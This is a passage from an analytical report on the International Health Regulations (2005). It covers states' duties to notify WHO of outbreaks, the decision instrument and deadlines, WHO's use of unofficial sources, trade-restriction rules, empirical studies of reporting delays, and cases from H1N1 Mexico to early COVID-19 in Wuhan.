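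At the national level, the report goes to the National IHR Focal Point, an office that WHO must be able to reach at all times. The Focal Point sends the state's urgent messages to WHO and gathers information from hospitals, ports and other government departments. Using a single office addresses the divisions between offices that SARS exposed in China. Some federal states found this hard to accept because their regions share responsibility for health.

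The Focal Point acts on behalf of its government, and the Regulations do not give it power to notify WHO against the government's wishes. The UK government's *International Health Regulations 2005*, guidance updated in September 2025, describes one country's procedure. The UK Health Security Agency is the Focal Point, and no other body is supposed to write to WHO on these matters. The agency must get sign-off from the health ministry before it sends a notification, and also before it informally tells WHO about an event that it has judged not notifiable. A government that wanted to hide an outbreak could use this step to block the report.

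### Four diseases and four questions

The ministry must now assess the cluster with the decision instrument, a flowchart in Annex 2 of the Regulations. The flowchart treats events in different ways:

- The state must notify WHO of even a single case of smallpox, polio caused by wild-type poliovirus, human influenza caused by a new subtype, or SARS.
- The state must work through four questions for cholera, pneumonic plague, yellow fever, West Nile fever, and viral haemorrhagic fevers such as Ebola. It must do the same for diseases of special national or regional concern.
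- The state must also work through the questions for any other event of potential international concern. The *Decision Instrument for the Assessment and Notification of Events* expressly includes events of unknown cause.

Cholera, plague and yellow fever therefore no longer require automatic notification. The four questions are:

1. Is the public health impact of the event serious?
2. Is the event unusual or unexpected?
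3. Is there a significant risk of international spread?
4. Is there a significant risk of restrictions on international travel or trade?

If the answer to any two is yes, the state must notify WHO.

The port cluster easily qualifies. *Examples for the Application of the Decision Instrument*, a set of non-binding prompts attached to the flowchart, suggests asking whether the number of cases or deaths is large for the place, time or population. Seven severe cases and two deaths in one hospital within two weeks would probably meet that test. The pneumonia is also unusual, because none of the standard tests can identify its cause. Two yes answers are enough, and the infected nurses and the ships leaving the port suggest a third.

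Under the fourth question, the prospect of restrictions counts as a reason to report an outbreak, even though it also tempts a government that fears for its trade to hide one. A ministry that keeps quiet because it expects its neighbours to close their ports has, in effect, answered yes to that question.

The flowchart's weakness is that the state answers the questions itself, and most of them call for judgement. An official who wants to avoid notifying WHO can call the cluster a bad run of seasonal influenza. On that reading, the impact is ordinary, the event is expected, and the state has no duty to notify. China gave WHO a similar answer in December 2002, and a ministry using the flowchart could still give it, honestly or dishonestly.

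The instrument seems reasonably clear. WHO's *Annex 2 of the International Health Regulations (2005)* summarises studies by researchers at the universities of Ottawa and Geneva of how Focal Points used it. The researchers concluded that problems with the flowchart were unlikely to be what kept states from notifying. They pointed instead to poor surveillance, poor flow of information within countries, and political worry about travel and trade restrictions.

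### When the 24 hours begin

Article 6 requires a state to notify WHO within 24 hours of assessing the event. The period does not start with the first case or the first hospital report. The table follows the port cluster through the procedure, with every deadline met.

| Day | What happens (invented) | Time limit in the 2005 text |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The dock worker falls ill | None |
| 12 | The doctor notices seven similar cases | None |
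| 13 | The hospital tells the city health office | "Immediately" |
| 15 | The city health office confirms the cases and tells the ministry | "Immediately" |
| 17 | The ministry completes its assessment | 48 hours for urgent events |
| 18 | The Focal Point notifies WHO | 24 hours from the assessment |

WHO hears of the outbreak 17 days after the first patient fell ill, and the Regulations set a limit in hours for only the last three of those days. A more reluctant state can take longer without clearly breaking the rules, because nobody has defined "immediately". The city office can, for example, spend a week confirming the cases.

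The 48-hour limit is weaker than it looks, because Annex 1 sets it out as part of a capacity that states must develop, the ability to assess all reports of urgent events within 48 hours, and Article 6 does not include it. Resolve to Save Lives' *IHR Key Obligations and Rights for States Parties*, a summary by a global health organisation, treats it as a deadline for the assessment itself. But a government that wanted more time could answer that it has the capacity and that this case was difficult. Several governments saw this gap, and a compilation of proposed amendments published by WHO (2023) contains wording from India, New Zealand and the United States, and similar wording from Russia and Malaysia, that would have put a 48-hour limit into Article 6.

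A state can also prolong its assessment by waiting for laboratory results. Under the UK guidance, the 24 hours for notifying WHO of an always-notifiable disease start when the case is confirmed. If UK experts strongly suspect such a disease but have not confirmed it, the Focal Point "may" discuss it with WHO.

The 2005 deadline has a less definite starting point than the one it replaced. Under the 1969 Regulations, the 24 hours ran from the moment a health administration learned of the first case, which was workable for a short list of known diseases. The 2005 duty is much wider and covers unknown diseases too, so someone must decide whether an event matters to other countries. A deadline that started with the first case would often expire before anyone had recognised the outbreak.

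### Notification, unusual events and consultation

When the ministry notifies WHO on day 18, it must also report any health measures it has taken, such as quarantining ships. Article 6 then requires it to keep sending timely, accurate and sufficiently detailed information, including, where possible, laboratory results, case and death counts, and how it defines a case. False figures like those the Chinese health minister gave in April 2003 would breach this duty.

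Suppose the ministry suspects an accident at a research laboratory near the port. Under Article 7, a state with evidence of an unexpected or unusual event that may constitute a PHEIC must give WHO all relevant public health information, "irrespective of origin or source". That phrase covers accidents and attacks as well as natural outbreaks. Negotiators argued over events of this kind until the last session, because some of the questions overlapped with arms control. In Whelan's compromise text of January 2005, the passage on sharing information about a suspected deliberate release was still in brackets, which mark disputed wording. The final article does not mention deliberate release and covers it only through the general phrase about origin or source.

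Article 8 lets a state consult WHO about an event that does not require notification, especially when the state has too little information to complete the flowchart. On day 15 the ministry could tell WHO what it knows and ask for help assessing the evidence. This helps an honest official who has a cluster of cases and no diagnosis, but consultation is voluntary, so an official who would rather wait can still do so.

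### When WHO hears from someone else

The largest change from 1969 is that Article 9 allows WHO to consider reports from other sources, even if the state stays silent. On day 14 a nurse at the hospital writes online about her sick colleagues, and a monitoring network passes the post to WHO. WHO must assess the report. Before acting on it, WHO must consult the state and try to obtain verification, meaning the state's confirmation or denial of the event.

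Article 10 legally obliges the state to respond to WHO's question. If WHO writes to the Focal Point on day 15, the government must reply or acknowledge the request by day 16, and must provide whatever public health information is available within the same 24 hours. The nurse's post has therefore brought forward the state's first duty to WHO by two days.

A state can reply quickly but falsely. WHO must also offer to work with the state to assess the outbreak, which may include helping national authorities with an on-site assessment. The state may refuse this offer. The only consequence of refusal under Article 10 is that WHO may share what it knows with other states if the size of the risk justifies it, while taking the refusing state's views into account.

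Other governments can also reveal the outbreak. On day 16 the engineer of a ship that had called at the port enters a hospital in a neighbouring country with the same pneumonia. When an imported case gives a country evidence of a risk outside its territory, Article 9 requires it to inform WHO, as far as practicable, within 24 hours of receiving that evidence. The ministry in the port's country would therefore have to expect a report from abroad by day 17, before its own deadline. If the disease spreads along shipping routes, reports from other governments may be harder to suppress than a nurse's post.

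A nurse who reports an outbreak to WHO gets little protection from the Regulations. WHO must share the information it receives with the States Parties, and it may keep her identity confidential "only where it is duly justified". The Regulations do not prohibit her own government from punishing her. Exposing concealment depends on people like Jiang Yanyong, but the new rules would not have protected him from punishment either if they had applied in 2003.

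### Who else learns of a notification

A government that notifies WHO early gets a limited promise of confidentiality in return. Under Article 11, WHO uses what a state has notified, or has told it in consultation, to verify, assess and assist. It does not make the information generally available to other states until one of several conditions holds:

- The Director-General has declared a PHEIC.
- WHO has confirmed that the disease is spreading internationally.
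- There is evidence that control measures are unlikely to succeed, or that the state cannot carry them out.
- The movement of travellers or goods requires international control measures immediately.

WHO must consult the affected state before releasing any information. It may inform the public only if it has already made the information available to other states, news of the event is already public, and people need an authoritative account.

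The protection does not cover what WHO learns from a newspaper or a doctor, so a state that reports first has some control over timing that it would lose if it waited to be found out. But the protection lasts only while the outbreak stays contained. In the port city, it would end as soon as WHO confirmed that the engineer's illness abroad was linked to the outbreak.

### Declaring an emergency

A notification is a warning that an event may become a public health emergency of international concern (PHEIC), and most notifications need not lead to one. The Regulations define a PHEIC as an extraordinary event that poses a risk to other states through the international spread of disease and may require a coordinated international response. Under Article 12, the WHO Director-General decides whether an event is a PHEIC.

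If the Director-General thinks that the port outbreak is a public health emergency of international concern, WHO consults the affected government. If the two don't agree within 48 hours, the Director-General can still declare an emergency after hearing from an Emergency Committee of outside experts, at least one of whom should be nominated by the government. The government may present its case to the committee but may not ask for a postponement. Neither the government nor the committee can veto the declaration.

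This was a substantial transfer of authority, because a declaration can seriously harm a country. Whelan reports that not all delegations accepted it at first. She saw no realistic alternative, since someone reasonably free of political interference had to make the decision. The governments asked for broad consultation in exchange.

After a declaration, the Director-General issues temporary recommendations, which may advise the affected country on its response and other countries on travel and trade. The 2005 Regulations gave WHO clear legal authority for travel advice, which it had lacked during SARS. The recommendations are not binding and expire after three months unless WHO extends them.

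### What other states may do to trade and travel

Peru and India had faced trade restrictions after reporting outbreaks. Article 43 is meant to protect reporting states from excessive restrictions. Suppose that after the port outbreak becomes known, one neighbour refuses entry to all ships from the city and another bans food from the entire country.

States may adopt health measures that go beyond WHO's recommendations, but a measure must not restrict traffic more than a reasonably available alternative that would protect health equally well. The state must base the measure on scientific principles and evidence of a health risk. If the measure refuses entry to people or goods, or delays them for more than 24 hours, the state must generally tell WHO within 48 hours of introducing it and explain the health reasons. WHO may ask the state to reconsider. The state must review the measure within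 three months, and any country affected by it may request consultations.

The food ban would be hard to defend for a disease that spreads between people in hospitals. It is less clear whether the ban on ships could be defended. Article 43 lets a state rely on "available information" where scientific evidence is insufficient, and evidence is always scarce in the first weeks of a new disease. The article therefore restrains states least when frightened neighbours are most likely to act. During the negotiations, some governments wanted room for stricter measures, and others feared that those governments would use precaution as an excuse to obstruct trade. The wording leaves that disagreement largely unsettled.

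The old Regulations set the maximum measures that a state could take against each listed disease, though states often ignored these limits. Fidler explains that WHO could not set such limits for an open-ended range of events, so it had to use general principles instead. Covering unknown diseases therefore made both the trade protections and the notification deadline vaguer. Article 43 also binds only governments, so it does not constrain the choices of importers and travellers.

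### What happens when states disagree

If the port's country considers the food ban illegal, Article 56 requires the two governments to negotiate. They may also agree to take the dispute to the Director-General, who must make every effort to settle it. Binding arbitration is possible only if both have accepted it. A dispute between a state and WHO goes to the World Health Assembly, where other governments decide it.

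The 1998 draft proposed a stronger procedure, a Committee of Arbitration that could issue binding rulings on disputes between states. Fidler reports that the idea was quickly abandoned. Later drafts kept a milder version, in which a committee of experts would give its views, which would bind the parties only if they had agreed to that beforehand. The compromise text of January 2005 omitted this version too. Whelan had left out proposals that seemed unlikely to win consensus.

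The injured country may have better prospects outside the Regulations. Article 56 preserves any right to use the procedures of other organisations, and members of the World Trade Organization can use its compulsory dispute procedure against a health measure that restricts imports of goods. That could help with the food ban, but not with a ban on travellers.

### A duty enforced by exposure

Fidler reads the 1998 arbitration proposal as a remedy for excessive trade measures. It seems to have had little to do with states that hid outbreaks, because WHO's access to unofficial sources was supposed to address the failure to notify. A government would report because it expected WHO to find out anyway. The final text also relies on that expectation. It contains no fine, suspension or other penalty for a state that breaks Article 6, and WHO cannot send inspectors without the state's consent.

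In the inequality between reporting and hiding, the Regulations mainly raise p, the chance of discovery. They do this through unofficial reports, mandatory replies and reports from other states. With the invented figures used earlier, reporting was the government's better choice once p exceeded 77%. Raising p from 50% to 80% would therefore change its decision, even without a penalty.

The promise of restraint in trade gives states less reason to report, because Article 43 protects a state from measures stricter than the risk justifies whether it concealed its outbreak or reported it on the first day. In the invented example, a general reduction in trade losses like this lowered the threshold least. The confidentiality in Article 11 is better targeted, because a state gets it by coming forward, but it is temporary. The Regulations add little to the aid that a reporting state can expect. WHO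 may offer assistance, and states undertake to help one another "to the extent possible", but the Regulations specify no sums.

Exposure is also limited as a method of enforcement because it works best once an outbreak has reached a hospital whose staff are willing to talk or a patient has crossed a border. A state that can silence its doctors keeps p low in the early weeks, when a warning would be most useful. An inspection could partly solve this problem, because a visiting team can count the patients in a ward. It could also check a denial that outsiders doubt but cannot disprove.

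Defenders of the text answer that sovereign states would not have accepted more. The negotiating record gives this some support. Member states replaced the looser wording on inspections in May 2003, when SARS had given them strong reason to want a powerful WHO. In December 2004 a panel advising the UN Secretary-General suggested that the Security Council could send experts to a serious outbreak and compel states to comply. Whelan regarded this as a threat to the talks, which were trying to get more than 190 countries to join a binding agreement voluntarily. UN officials in New York had to be told how sensitive the matter was. Any state could also have rejected the finished Regulations, and a strict treaty would have failed in its main purpose if the states most likely to hide an outbreak had stayed out.

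The defence is stronger for inspections than for disputes. Whelan's text left out proposals that looked unlikely to win consensus, but this does not show that governments would have refused to sign if the proposals had stayed in. Delegations that disliked the Director-General's power to declare an emergency eventually accepted it, so resistance could be overcome. Whelan credited the outcome to unusual conditions, in which the forum seemed technical and every government feared a disease that nobody could yet name. She doubted that governments would have been as united over a specific threat that endangered some of them more than others.

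## Did states report sooner after the 2005 Regulations took effect?

The public learned of outbreaks somewhat sooner after 2005 than before, but it is much less clear that governments reported them sooner because of the new Regulations. States notify WHO in confidence, so researchers have mostly measured the time between an outbreak's first case and the first public news of it, which is easier to observe.

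### From the first case to the first public report

Chan and colleagues published the first large study of these delays in 2010. They used 281 outbreaks that WHO had announced between 1996 and 2009 in its Disease Outbreak News, a series of public bulletins. *Global Capacity for Emerging Infectious Disease Detection, 1996–2014* (Kluberg, Mekaru and colleagues, 2016) added five more years, for a total of 347 outbreaks. More than half were in Africa, and 93 were of cholera.

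| | Chan and colleagues, 1996–2009 | Kluberg and colleagues, 1996–2014 |
|---|---|---|
| Median time from start to discovery | 23 days | 20 days |
| Median time from start to public report | 32 days | 32 days |
| Yearly gain in speed of discovery | 7.3% | 5.5% |
| Yearly gain in speed of public reporting | 6.2% | 2.5% |

A yearly gain of 5.5% means that an undiscovered outbreak was 5.5% more likely to be discovered on any given day than a similar outbreak a year earlier. The yearly gain for public reporting fell from 6.2% in the earlier study to 2.5% in the later one. Because the later study includes the earlier one's outbreaks, this drop suggests that public reporting improved little, if at all, after 2009.

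Until 2007, an average of 2.5 outbreaks a year went undiscovered for more than 102 days, and after that none did. But the typical delay was still long for a fast-moving disease. Laxminarayan and colleagues cite modelling suggesting that health workers could contain an emerging avian influenza pandemic if they learned of spread between people within three weeks of the first case. The median outbreak became public a week and a half after that three-week point.

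These figures do not show whether states met their 24-hour deadline. Kluberg and colleagues dated "discovery" to the earliest of several events, such as a laboratory result, a medical visit or an alert. They dated "public communication" to the first public report by anyone, whether a local official, WHO or a monitoring network such as ProMED. If a doctor leaks news of an outbreak against the government's wishes, the measured delay therefore shortens just as it would after an official report.

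The data also leave out any outbreak that a state hid successfully. Quah, Jin and Hammer (2026) warn in *Reporting trends and seasonality in the World Health Organization's Disease Outbreak News* that WHO publishes the bulletins selectively and that they do not fully represent the world's outbreaks. If the Regulations persuaded a secretive government to report outbreaks it would otherwise have hidden, but only after long delays, the average delay could have risen.

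In the most democratic quarter of the sample, the median outbreak took 17 days to discover and 23 to become public. In the least democratic quarter, the figures were 10 and 32.5 days. The apparently longer delay between discovery and publication there hints at concealment. However, Kluberg and colleagues saw no noteworthy trend across political systems, and the groups also differ in their diseases and regions.

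### Law, the internet or better laboratories

Kluberg and colleagues compared outbreaks before and after the Regulations took effect in June 2007. The daily chance of discovery was 84% higher afterwards. If that chance stays the same from day to day, the increase shortens the average wait for discovery by about 46%. They overstate the change by calling it an 84% reduction in delay. The daily chance of a public report was only 18% higher, a difference that could be random variation.

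They then repeated the comparison with June of other years as the dividing line. The difference in discovery was largest for 2005, two years before the Regulations took effect. States may have started to prepare as soon as they agreed on the text. But SARS had also frightened governments into improving their surveillance, and more people were getting online every year, so the gain cannot be credited to the legal duty alone.

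The study *Is the reporting timeliness gap for avian flu and H1N1 outbreaks* has the same difficulty. ProMED posted news of outbreaks an average of 4.09 days before WHO did, and this gap narrowed after 2003. The study attributes the narrowing to governments' awareness of the need for timely reporting, as shown by their adoption of the 2005 Regulations, but the sharp drop came in 2003, before those Regulations existed. The gap is also a poor measure of how honest a government is, because it was longer for free countries than for unfree ones, perhaps because ProMED hears from free countries sooner.

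Internet use is a better-supported explanation for faster reporting. *Internet and Free Press Are Associated with Reduced Lags in Global Outbreak Reporting* (McAlarnen, Smith and colleagues, 2014) modelled the delay before the first public report for 318 of the outbreaks from 1996 to 2009. Press freedom and internet use had the strongest links to shorter delays. The model's expected delay was more than a month in a country without internet users and one day in a country where 75 of every 100 people were online. China's expected delay fell from 13.3 days in 2003 to 5.7 in 2009.

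This is a correlation, and part of it may come from how the delay was measured, because monitoring networks that search the web will find outbreaks sooner in countries with more web pages. But the result fits the history of SARS, when text messages and a ProMED post appeared a day or more before China's announcement.

Better laboratories probably explain less of the gain. In Kluberg and colleagues' data, the median outbreak was confirmed by a laboratory on day 36, after most outbreaks had become public. McAlarnen and colleagues found that countries that spent more on health were, if anything, slightly slower to report, though the link was weak. Laboratories still matter a great deal for an unknown disease, because nobody can announce a new virus before someone has identified it.

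These explanations don't distinguish states that cannot report from states that do not want to. In *Concealing Disease* (2019), the political scientist Catherine Worsnop examined this distinction using data on how quickly states reported outbreaks from 1996 to 2014. She found evidence that unwillingness as well as inability delayed reports. She concluded that improving surveillance may not be enough unless reporting also does governments less economic and political harm.

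### Mexico and South Africa lost by reporting

Those costs remained high under the 2005 Regulations. In April 2009 WHO asked Mexico about an outbreak of respiratory illness in the village of La Gloria, Veracruz, and Mexico confirmed the outbreak on 12 April. On 18 April the United States told WHO about a new H1N1 influenza virus in two Californian children. A Canadian laboratory found the same virus in Mexican samples on 23 April, and Mexico announced the finding that day.

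Mexico does not appear to have caused much avoidable delay. *Did Advances in Global Surveillance and Notification Systems Make a Difference*, a retrospective analysis, concludes that a global alert might have come about a week earlier if American laboratories had tested the Californian samples more urgently. By then the virus had already spread through both countries, helped by Easter travel. Nothing either country had detected was exceptional by itself at the end of a normal flu season, and they recognised the pandemic by sharing their findings.

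WHO declared its first public health emergency of international concern on 25 April. It advised governments not to close borders or restrict travel, but many imposed restrictions anyway. Argentina and Cuba suspended flights from Mexico, China quarantined healthy Mexican travellers, and several countries banned Mexican pork, although properly cooked pork does not transmit influenza. The economists Dunia Rassy and Richard Smith later estimated that Mexico lost almost a million foreign visitors over five months, worth about $2.8 billion. Travellers' own fears and Mexico's decision to shut much of its capital for several days account for part of that loss.

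Worsnop (2016), in *Domestic politics and the WHO's International Health Regulations*, counted 47 states that imposed trade or travel barriers during the H1N1 pandemic against WHO's advice. She argues that leaders use barriers as political cover, because a closed border shows voters that the government is acting, even if the closure does little to stop the disease. A leader who expects voters to reward a ban therefore still has a reason to impose one when medical advice is against it.

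Before an outbreak, every state benefits if all of them agree not to punish the one that reports. Once an outbreak becomes public, each government faces its own frightened voters, so it cannot credibly promise in advance not to impose barriers. Worsnop (2017), in *Provoking Barriers*, identifies this as a reason to conceal outbreaks. Close to a quarter of states imposed barriers against WHO's advice in 2009, and a similar share did so during the 2014 Ebola outbreak. Worsnop also argues that declaring an emergency may make matters worse, because it raises alarm without adding consequences for states that ignore WHO's recommendations.

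Southern Africa had the same experience twelve years later. South African scientists found a heavily mutated variant of the COVID-19 virus in November 2021, and the country reported it to WHO on 24 November. The next day, the United Kingdom announced a ban on flights from six southern African countries. On 26 November, WHO named the variant Omicron, and the European Union and the United States also announced restrictions. The American ban covered eight countries, most of which had reported no Omicron cases.

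South Africa's foreign ministry complained that the bans punished the country for its skill in genetic sequencing. WHO called for borders to stay open, but it had no power to lift the bans. The bans also came too late to keep the variant out. Dutch health authorities later found Omicron in samples taken in the Netherlands on 19 and 23 November, before South Africa reported the variant to WHO or any ban began. Britain removed the countries from its list in mid-December, and the United States lifted its ban at the end of the month.

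In both cases, Article 43, which limits trade and travel measures, did not protect governments that reported promptly. Neither case shows that the losses led anyone to hide the next outbreak. South African scientists reported two more Omicron subvariants, BA.4 and BA.5, in 2022. Their laboratories shared results openly with colleagues abroad, so the government would have found it hard to suppress news of a new variant even if it had wanted to. A government with firmer control over its scientists could conclude from the same events that it should hide the next outbreak.

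### How exposure worked in Saudi Arabia and Tanzania

Middle East respiratory syndrome (MERS), a disease caused by another coronavirus, tested the new rules on unofficial sources. In June 2012, a man entered a hospital in Jeddah, Saudi Arabia, with severe pneumonia and died eleven days later. Ali Mohamed Zaki, an Egyptian virologist at the hospital, could not identify the virus and sent a sample to a laboratory in Rotterdam, which found that it was a new coronavirus. Zaki announced it on ProMED in September, about three months after the patient sought care.

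Kluberg and colleagues attribute that delay to the lack of a definite diagnosis, and nothing suggests that the Saudi government knew about the virus and hid it. Zaki's post soon led doctors in London to test a patient from Qatar who had an unexplained respiratory illness, and the United Kingdom reported his infection with the new virus to WHO on 22 September. As one would expect from the text of the Regulations, WHO's ability to use a doctor's report did not protect Zaki, who lost his job and returned to Egypt.

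A larger gap in the Saudi figures emerged on 3 June 2014, when the health ministry announced that a review had found 113 cases missing from its count. The total rose from 575 cases to 688, and deaths rose from 190 to 282. The government had replaced the health minister in April and dismissed his deputy the day before the announcement.

The missing cases made up about a sixth of the new total. If ministry officials knew of them and left them out, that was concealment, and it breached the duty under Article 6 to keep sending WHO accurate case counts. If hospitals or laboratories had failed to pass them on, the problem resembled the one between Beijing's military hospitals and the Chinese health ministry. The published totals don't show which happened. In either case, WHO's access to unofficial sources had revealed the disease, but an accurate count came only after a new team replaced the old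 one at the ministry.

WHO used publicity more directly against Tanzania in 2019, during a large Ebola epidemic in the neighbouring Democratic Republic of the Congo. On 10 September WHO heard from unofficial sources that a person with suspected Ebola had died in Dar es Salaam. It then heard that a test had been positive and that the person's contacts were in quarantine, and it asked the government for information. On 14 September Tanzania replied that it had no Ebola, and it declined to have samples tested at a laboratory that works with WHO.

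On 21 September WHO described these events in a public bulletin. WHO said that Tanzania had not shared clinical data, the results of its investigations or the details of laboratory tests, and that this made the risk hard to assess. The United States and Britain then warned travellers, and Tanzania summoned WHO's representative to explain the statement.

The complaint exposed the lack of evidence and had negative consequences for Tanzania, which is how the Regulations are supposed to work. But WHO could not obtain the evidence itself, so the complaint did not establish what the patient had died of. Nobody outside the government has publicly confirmed a case of Ebola in Tanzania from that time. Tanzania may have told the truth about Ebola and still broken its duty to provide information.

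### A wider test of WHO's power to publish

Saudi Arabia and Tanzania are only two countries. Ge (2025), in *Empowered by Information*, tested the effect of WHO's new power to publish across 151 countries. She starts from a model in which foreign governments respond to a severe outbreak with some mixture of aid and restrictions. If they are certain that the outbreak is severe, her formulas become:

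aid = (1 + α) / γ

restrictions = (1 − α) / λ

Here α measures how closely the state is tied to the main Western powers, from 0 to 1, while γ and λ set those powers' costs of giving aid and imposing restrictions. Closer ties bring more aid, because an outbreak in a partner country disrupts the powers' own economies. They also bring fewer restrictions, because cutting off a partner hurts the powers that do it.

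Without WHO's intervention, a state reports only if it expects more aid than restrictions. With invented costs of γ = 4 and λ = 2, a well-connected state (α = 0.8) can expect aid worth 0.45 and restrictions costing 0.10, so it reports. An isolated state (α = 0.1) can expect aid worth 0.275 and restrictions costing 0.45, so it hides the outbreak if it can. If WHO will publish the news anyway, the isolated state can't escape the restrictions by hiding, so it does better to report and avoid the embarrassment of being contradicted. The power to publish should therefore change the behaviour of isolated states most.

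Ge counted the Disease Outbreak News bulletins about each country from 1996 to 2019 and measured isolation by how differently a country voted from the United States at the United Nations. After 2005, bulletins increased more for countries that voted less like the United States. Voting differently from China or Russia had no such effect. The increase was clearest for diseases that frighten travellers, which supports the idea that fear of restrictions had kept these countries quiet.

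The size of the effect depends heavily on the statistical method. Ge's simplest estimate implies that one plus the number of bulletins rises by about 8% for each additional point of distance on the voting scale. The figure is about 38% when she allows for each country's own changing trend. Three-quarters of the country-years in her data had no bulletins.

More bulletins could also mean only that WHO had begun to publish without waiting for governments. But the result held when Ge removed bulletins that showed no sign of government cooperation, and when she allowed for differences in hospital beds and sanitation. She argues that health systems improve too slowly to explain a change that began at once. However, her data count bulletins and do not record how soon each government reported. She also dates the reform from 2005 because she reasons that SARS had already shown states that WHO would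 publish without their consent. If she is right, states responded to that demonstration at least as much as to a rule that became binding in 2007.

### Rewards for reporting

The best evidence that rewards increase reporting comes from a study of meningitis by Laxminarayan and colleagues. Fewer African countries reported cases under Saudi Arabia's vaccine rules for pilgrims, and more did once reporting could bring subsidised vaccine. Meningitis was not listed in the 1969 Regulations, so reporting changed without any change in countries' legal duty.

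The study uses reports to WHO from 1966 to 2002, and its main analysis starts in 1980. It leaves out 1988 and 1996 because the policies changed during those years. Comparing the periods without adjusting for differences between countries gives weak evidence of the fall after 1988 (p = 0.09) and strong evidence of the rise after 1996 (p < 0.01).

The total number of reported cases did not fall significantly under the Saudi rules, which suggests that the countries that stopped reporting mostly had few cases to report. Reporting fell much less in the worst-affected countries, although it should have fallen there too if pilgrims' vaccinations had simply prevented outbreaks.

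Comparing countries with and without Muslim populations gives only weak evidence that governments were protecting their pilgrims. The fall was larger in countries with Muslim populations, which fits that explanation, but the other group contained only six countries, and the estimate for it was too imprecise to be useful.

The vaccine was a suitable reward for reporting outbreaks. Governments had little reason to invent an epidemic, because the vaccine was useful mainly to countries that had one. They also could not get the vaccine while keeping an outbreak secret. The scheme had supplied close to 30 million doses by the time of the study.

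The World Bank tried a different approach. In 2017, after the slow response to Ebola in West Africa, it launched the Pandemic Emergency Financing Facility to get money to poor countries early in an outbreak. Investors bought $320 million of bonds, and insurers and other investors took on another $105 million of risk. They received regular payments, but would lose some of their money to the affected countries if an outbreak met certain conditions.

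Those conditions depended on deaths and spread, and the first report earned no payment. For Ebola, the insurance paid only after at least 250 people had died and the disease had killed at least 20 in a second country. The epidemic that began in the Democratic Republic of the Congo in 2018 killed more than 2,000 people, but almost none outside the country, so the insurance paid nothing. A separate cash fund with looser rules provided some money.

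For a coronavirus, the rules also required at least 12 weeks to pass from the start of the outbreak before the insurance paid. In April 2020, long after WHO had declared an emergency, it paid about $196 million for COVID-19 to 64 of the poorest countries. The World Bank then dropped its plans for a second version.

A government that notified WHO on the first day of an outbreak gained no more from the facility than it would have by waiting. The promised money depended on the death toll, so it did not count in the inequality as aid that a report brings (A). The facility's failure is therefore weak evidence against paying for reports, since it never paid for one. The failure does show why such a payment is hard to design. Investors want a trigger that nobody can dispute or manipulate. Deaths in two countries come close to that, but by the time they have occurred, it is too late for an early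 warning. The meningitis scheme used a lower threshold, based on weekly cases in the affected districts, and provided vaccine instead of cash.

### Which levers have evidence behind them

The evidence is strongest for making help depend on reporting, because the meningitis study has known dates, a comparison disease and a response in the expected direction. But the study covers only one disease in one region, and a dose of vaccine is worth more to a health ministry than most forms of help would be to a government worried about its tourist industry.

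The next factor is exposure, the chance that an outbreak will become public even if the state doesn't report it. Countries with a free press and many internet users have shorter delays, and Ge's results suggest that isolated states became more forthcoming once WHO would publish without their cooperation. Exposure doesn't always lead to full disclosure, as Saudi Arabia's undercount and Tanzania's refusal to supply evidence show.

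Many of the officials Talwar and colleagues surveyed lacked the staff and tests to recognise an outbreak, and better surveillance helps with that problem. But discovery sped up more than public reporting did, and Worsnop's findings suggest that part of the remaining delay comes from governments that know about an outbreak and wait to report it.

There is little evidence that the 24-hour legal deadline made states report sooner. The largest gains in reporting speed came before the Regulations took effect, and no study has compared notification dates with the deadline. The cases for penalties and for restraint in trade rest on argument alone. The 2005 Regulations contain no penalties for a state that fails to notify, so their effect has not been observed. It is reasonable to expect that governments would report sooner if they trusted their neighbours not to punish them, but Mexico and South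 Africa were punished after they reported, so nobody has yet been able to observe what states do when their neighbours show that restraint.

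## Did China break its duty to report COVID-19?

China had no legal duty to report SARS in 2003. By December 2019, when another unknown coronavirus appeared in the city of Wuhan, the 2005 Regulations required China to notify WHO within 24 hours of assessing such an outbreak. WHO first heard of the Wuhan cases on 31 December, from a news report and a notice on a city website.

Whether China missed its deadline depends on when the 24 hours began, which the Regulations leave unclear. The evidence of a breach is stronger for the next three weeks, when China held back laboratory results and case data.

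### The first alarms in Wuhan

The fullest public chronology comes from the Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response, which WHO's Director-General set up in 2020 after member states asked for a review. Helen Clark, a former prime minister of New Zealand, and Ellen Johnson Sirleaf, a former president of Liberia, led the panel. Its main report, *COVID-19: Make it the Last Pandemic* (2021), reports 41 COVID-19 patients in a group admitted to Wuhan hospitals between 16 December 2019 and 2 January 2020.

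On 24 December, doctors sent a private laboratory a sample from a pneumonia patient who was not responding to treatment. By 27 December, the company Vision Medicals had pieced together most of the genome of a new virus that closely resembled the SARS virus, and it alerted Wuhan officials. The Associated Press reported these events in *China delayed releasing coronavirus information for days at start of outbreak* (2020), an investigation published by the Los Angeles Times.

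A hospital also reported several cases to its district's disease-control centre on 27 December, according to a Chinese government white paper that *The impact of Public Health Emergency (PHE) on the news dissemination strength* summarises. On 29 December, local hospitals reported four cases through a surveillance system that China had created after SARS, according to *COVID-19: A Multidisciplinary Review*.

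On 30 December the Wuhan Municipal Health Commission sent hospitals two urgent notices about pneumonia of unknown cause linked to the Huanan Seafood Market. The notices leaked online. Medical workers were already exchanging messages about the cases, according to the Congressional Research Service's *COVID-19 and China* (2020), a chronology written for the US Congress.

One of them was Li Wenliang, an ophthalmologist at Wuhan Central Hospital, who told former classmates in a private chat group that seven people from the market had SARS. On 1 January, Wuhan's police announced that they had dealt with eight people for spreading rumours. On 3 January they made Li sign a reprimand accusing him of false statements that had "severely disturbed the social order". He went back to work, caught the virus and died on 7 February. In March, investigators from the central government criticised the reprimand,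 and the police withdrew it and apologised.

Li had named the wrong disease but was right about the danger. The city had already announced the outbreak when the police reprimanded him, so the reprimand could not have kept it secret. But it could discourage other doctors from speaking about what they saw next, including infections among their colleagues.

### Three routes to WHO

On the morning of 31 December, the Chinese business publication Finance Sina reported on one of the leaked notices. Taiwan's Centers for Disease Control noticed the coverage and emailed WHO asking for more information. ProMED, the email list that had carried early news of SARS, published a machine translation of the article, and WHO's system for searching public sources picked it up. That afternoon, Wuhan's health commission posted a bulletin on its website describing 27 cases. WHO's office in China saw it and told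 WHO's regional office for the Western Pacific.

The first two routes began with the leak, and the third with a public bulletin. The bulletin was an official statement but not a notification, because a notification has to go from the National IHR Focal Point to WHO.

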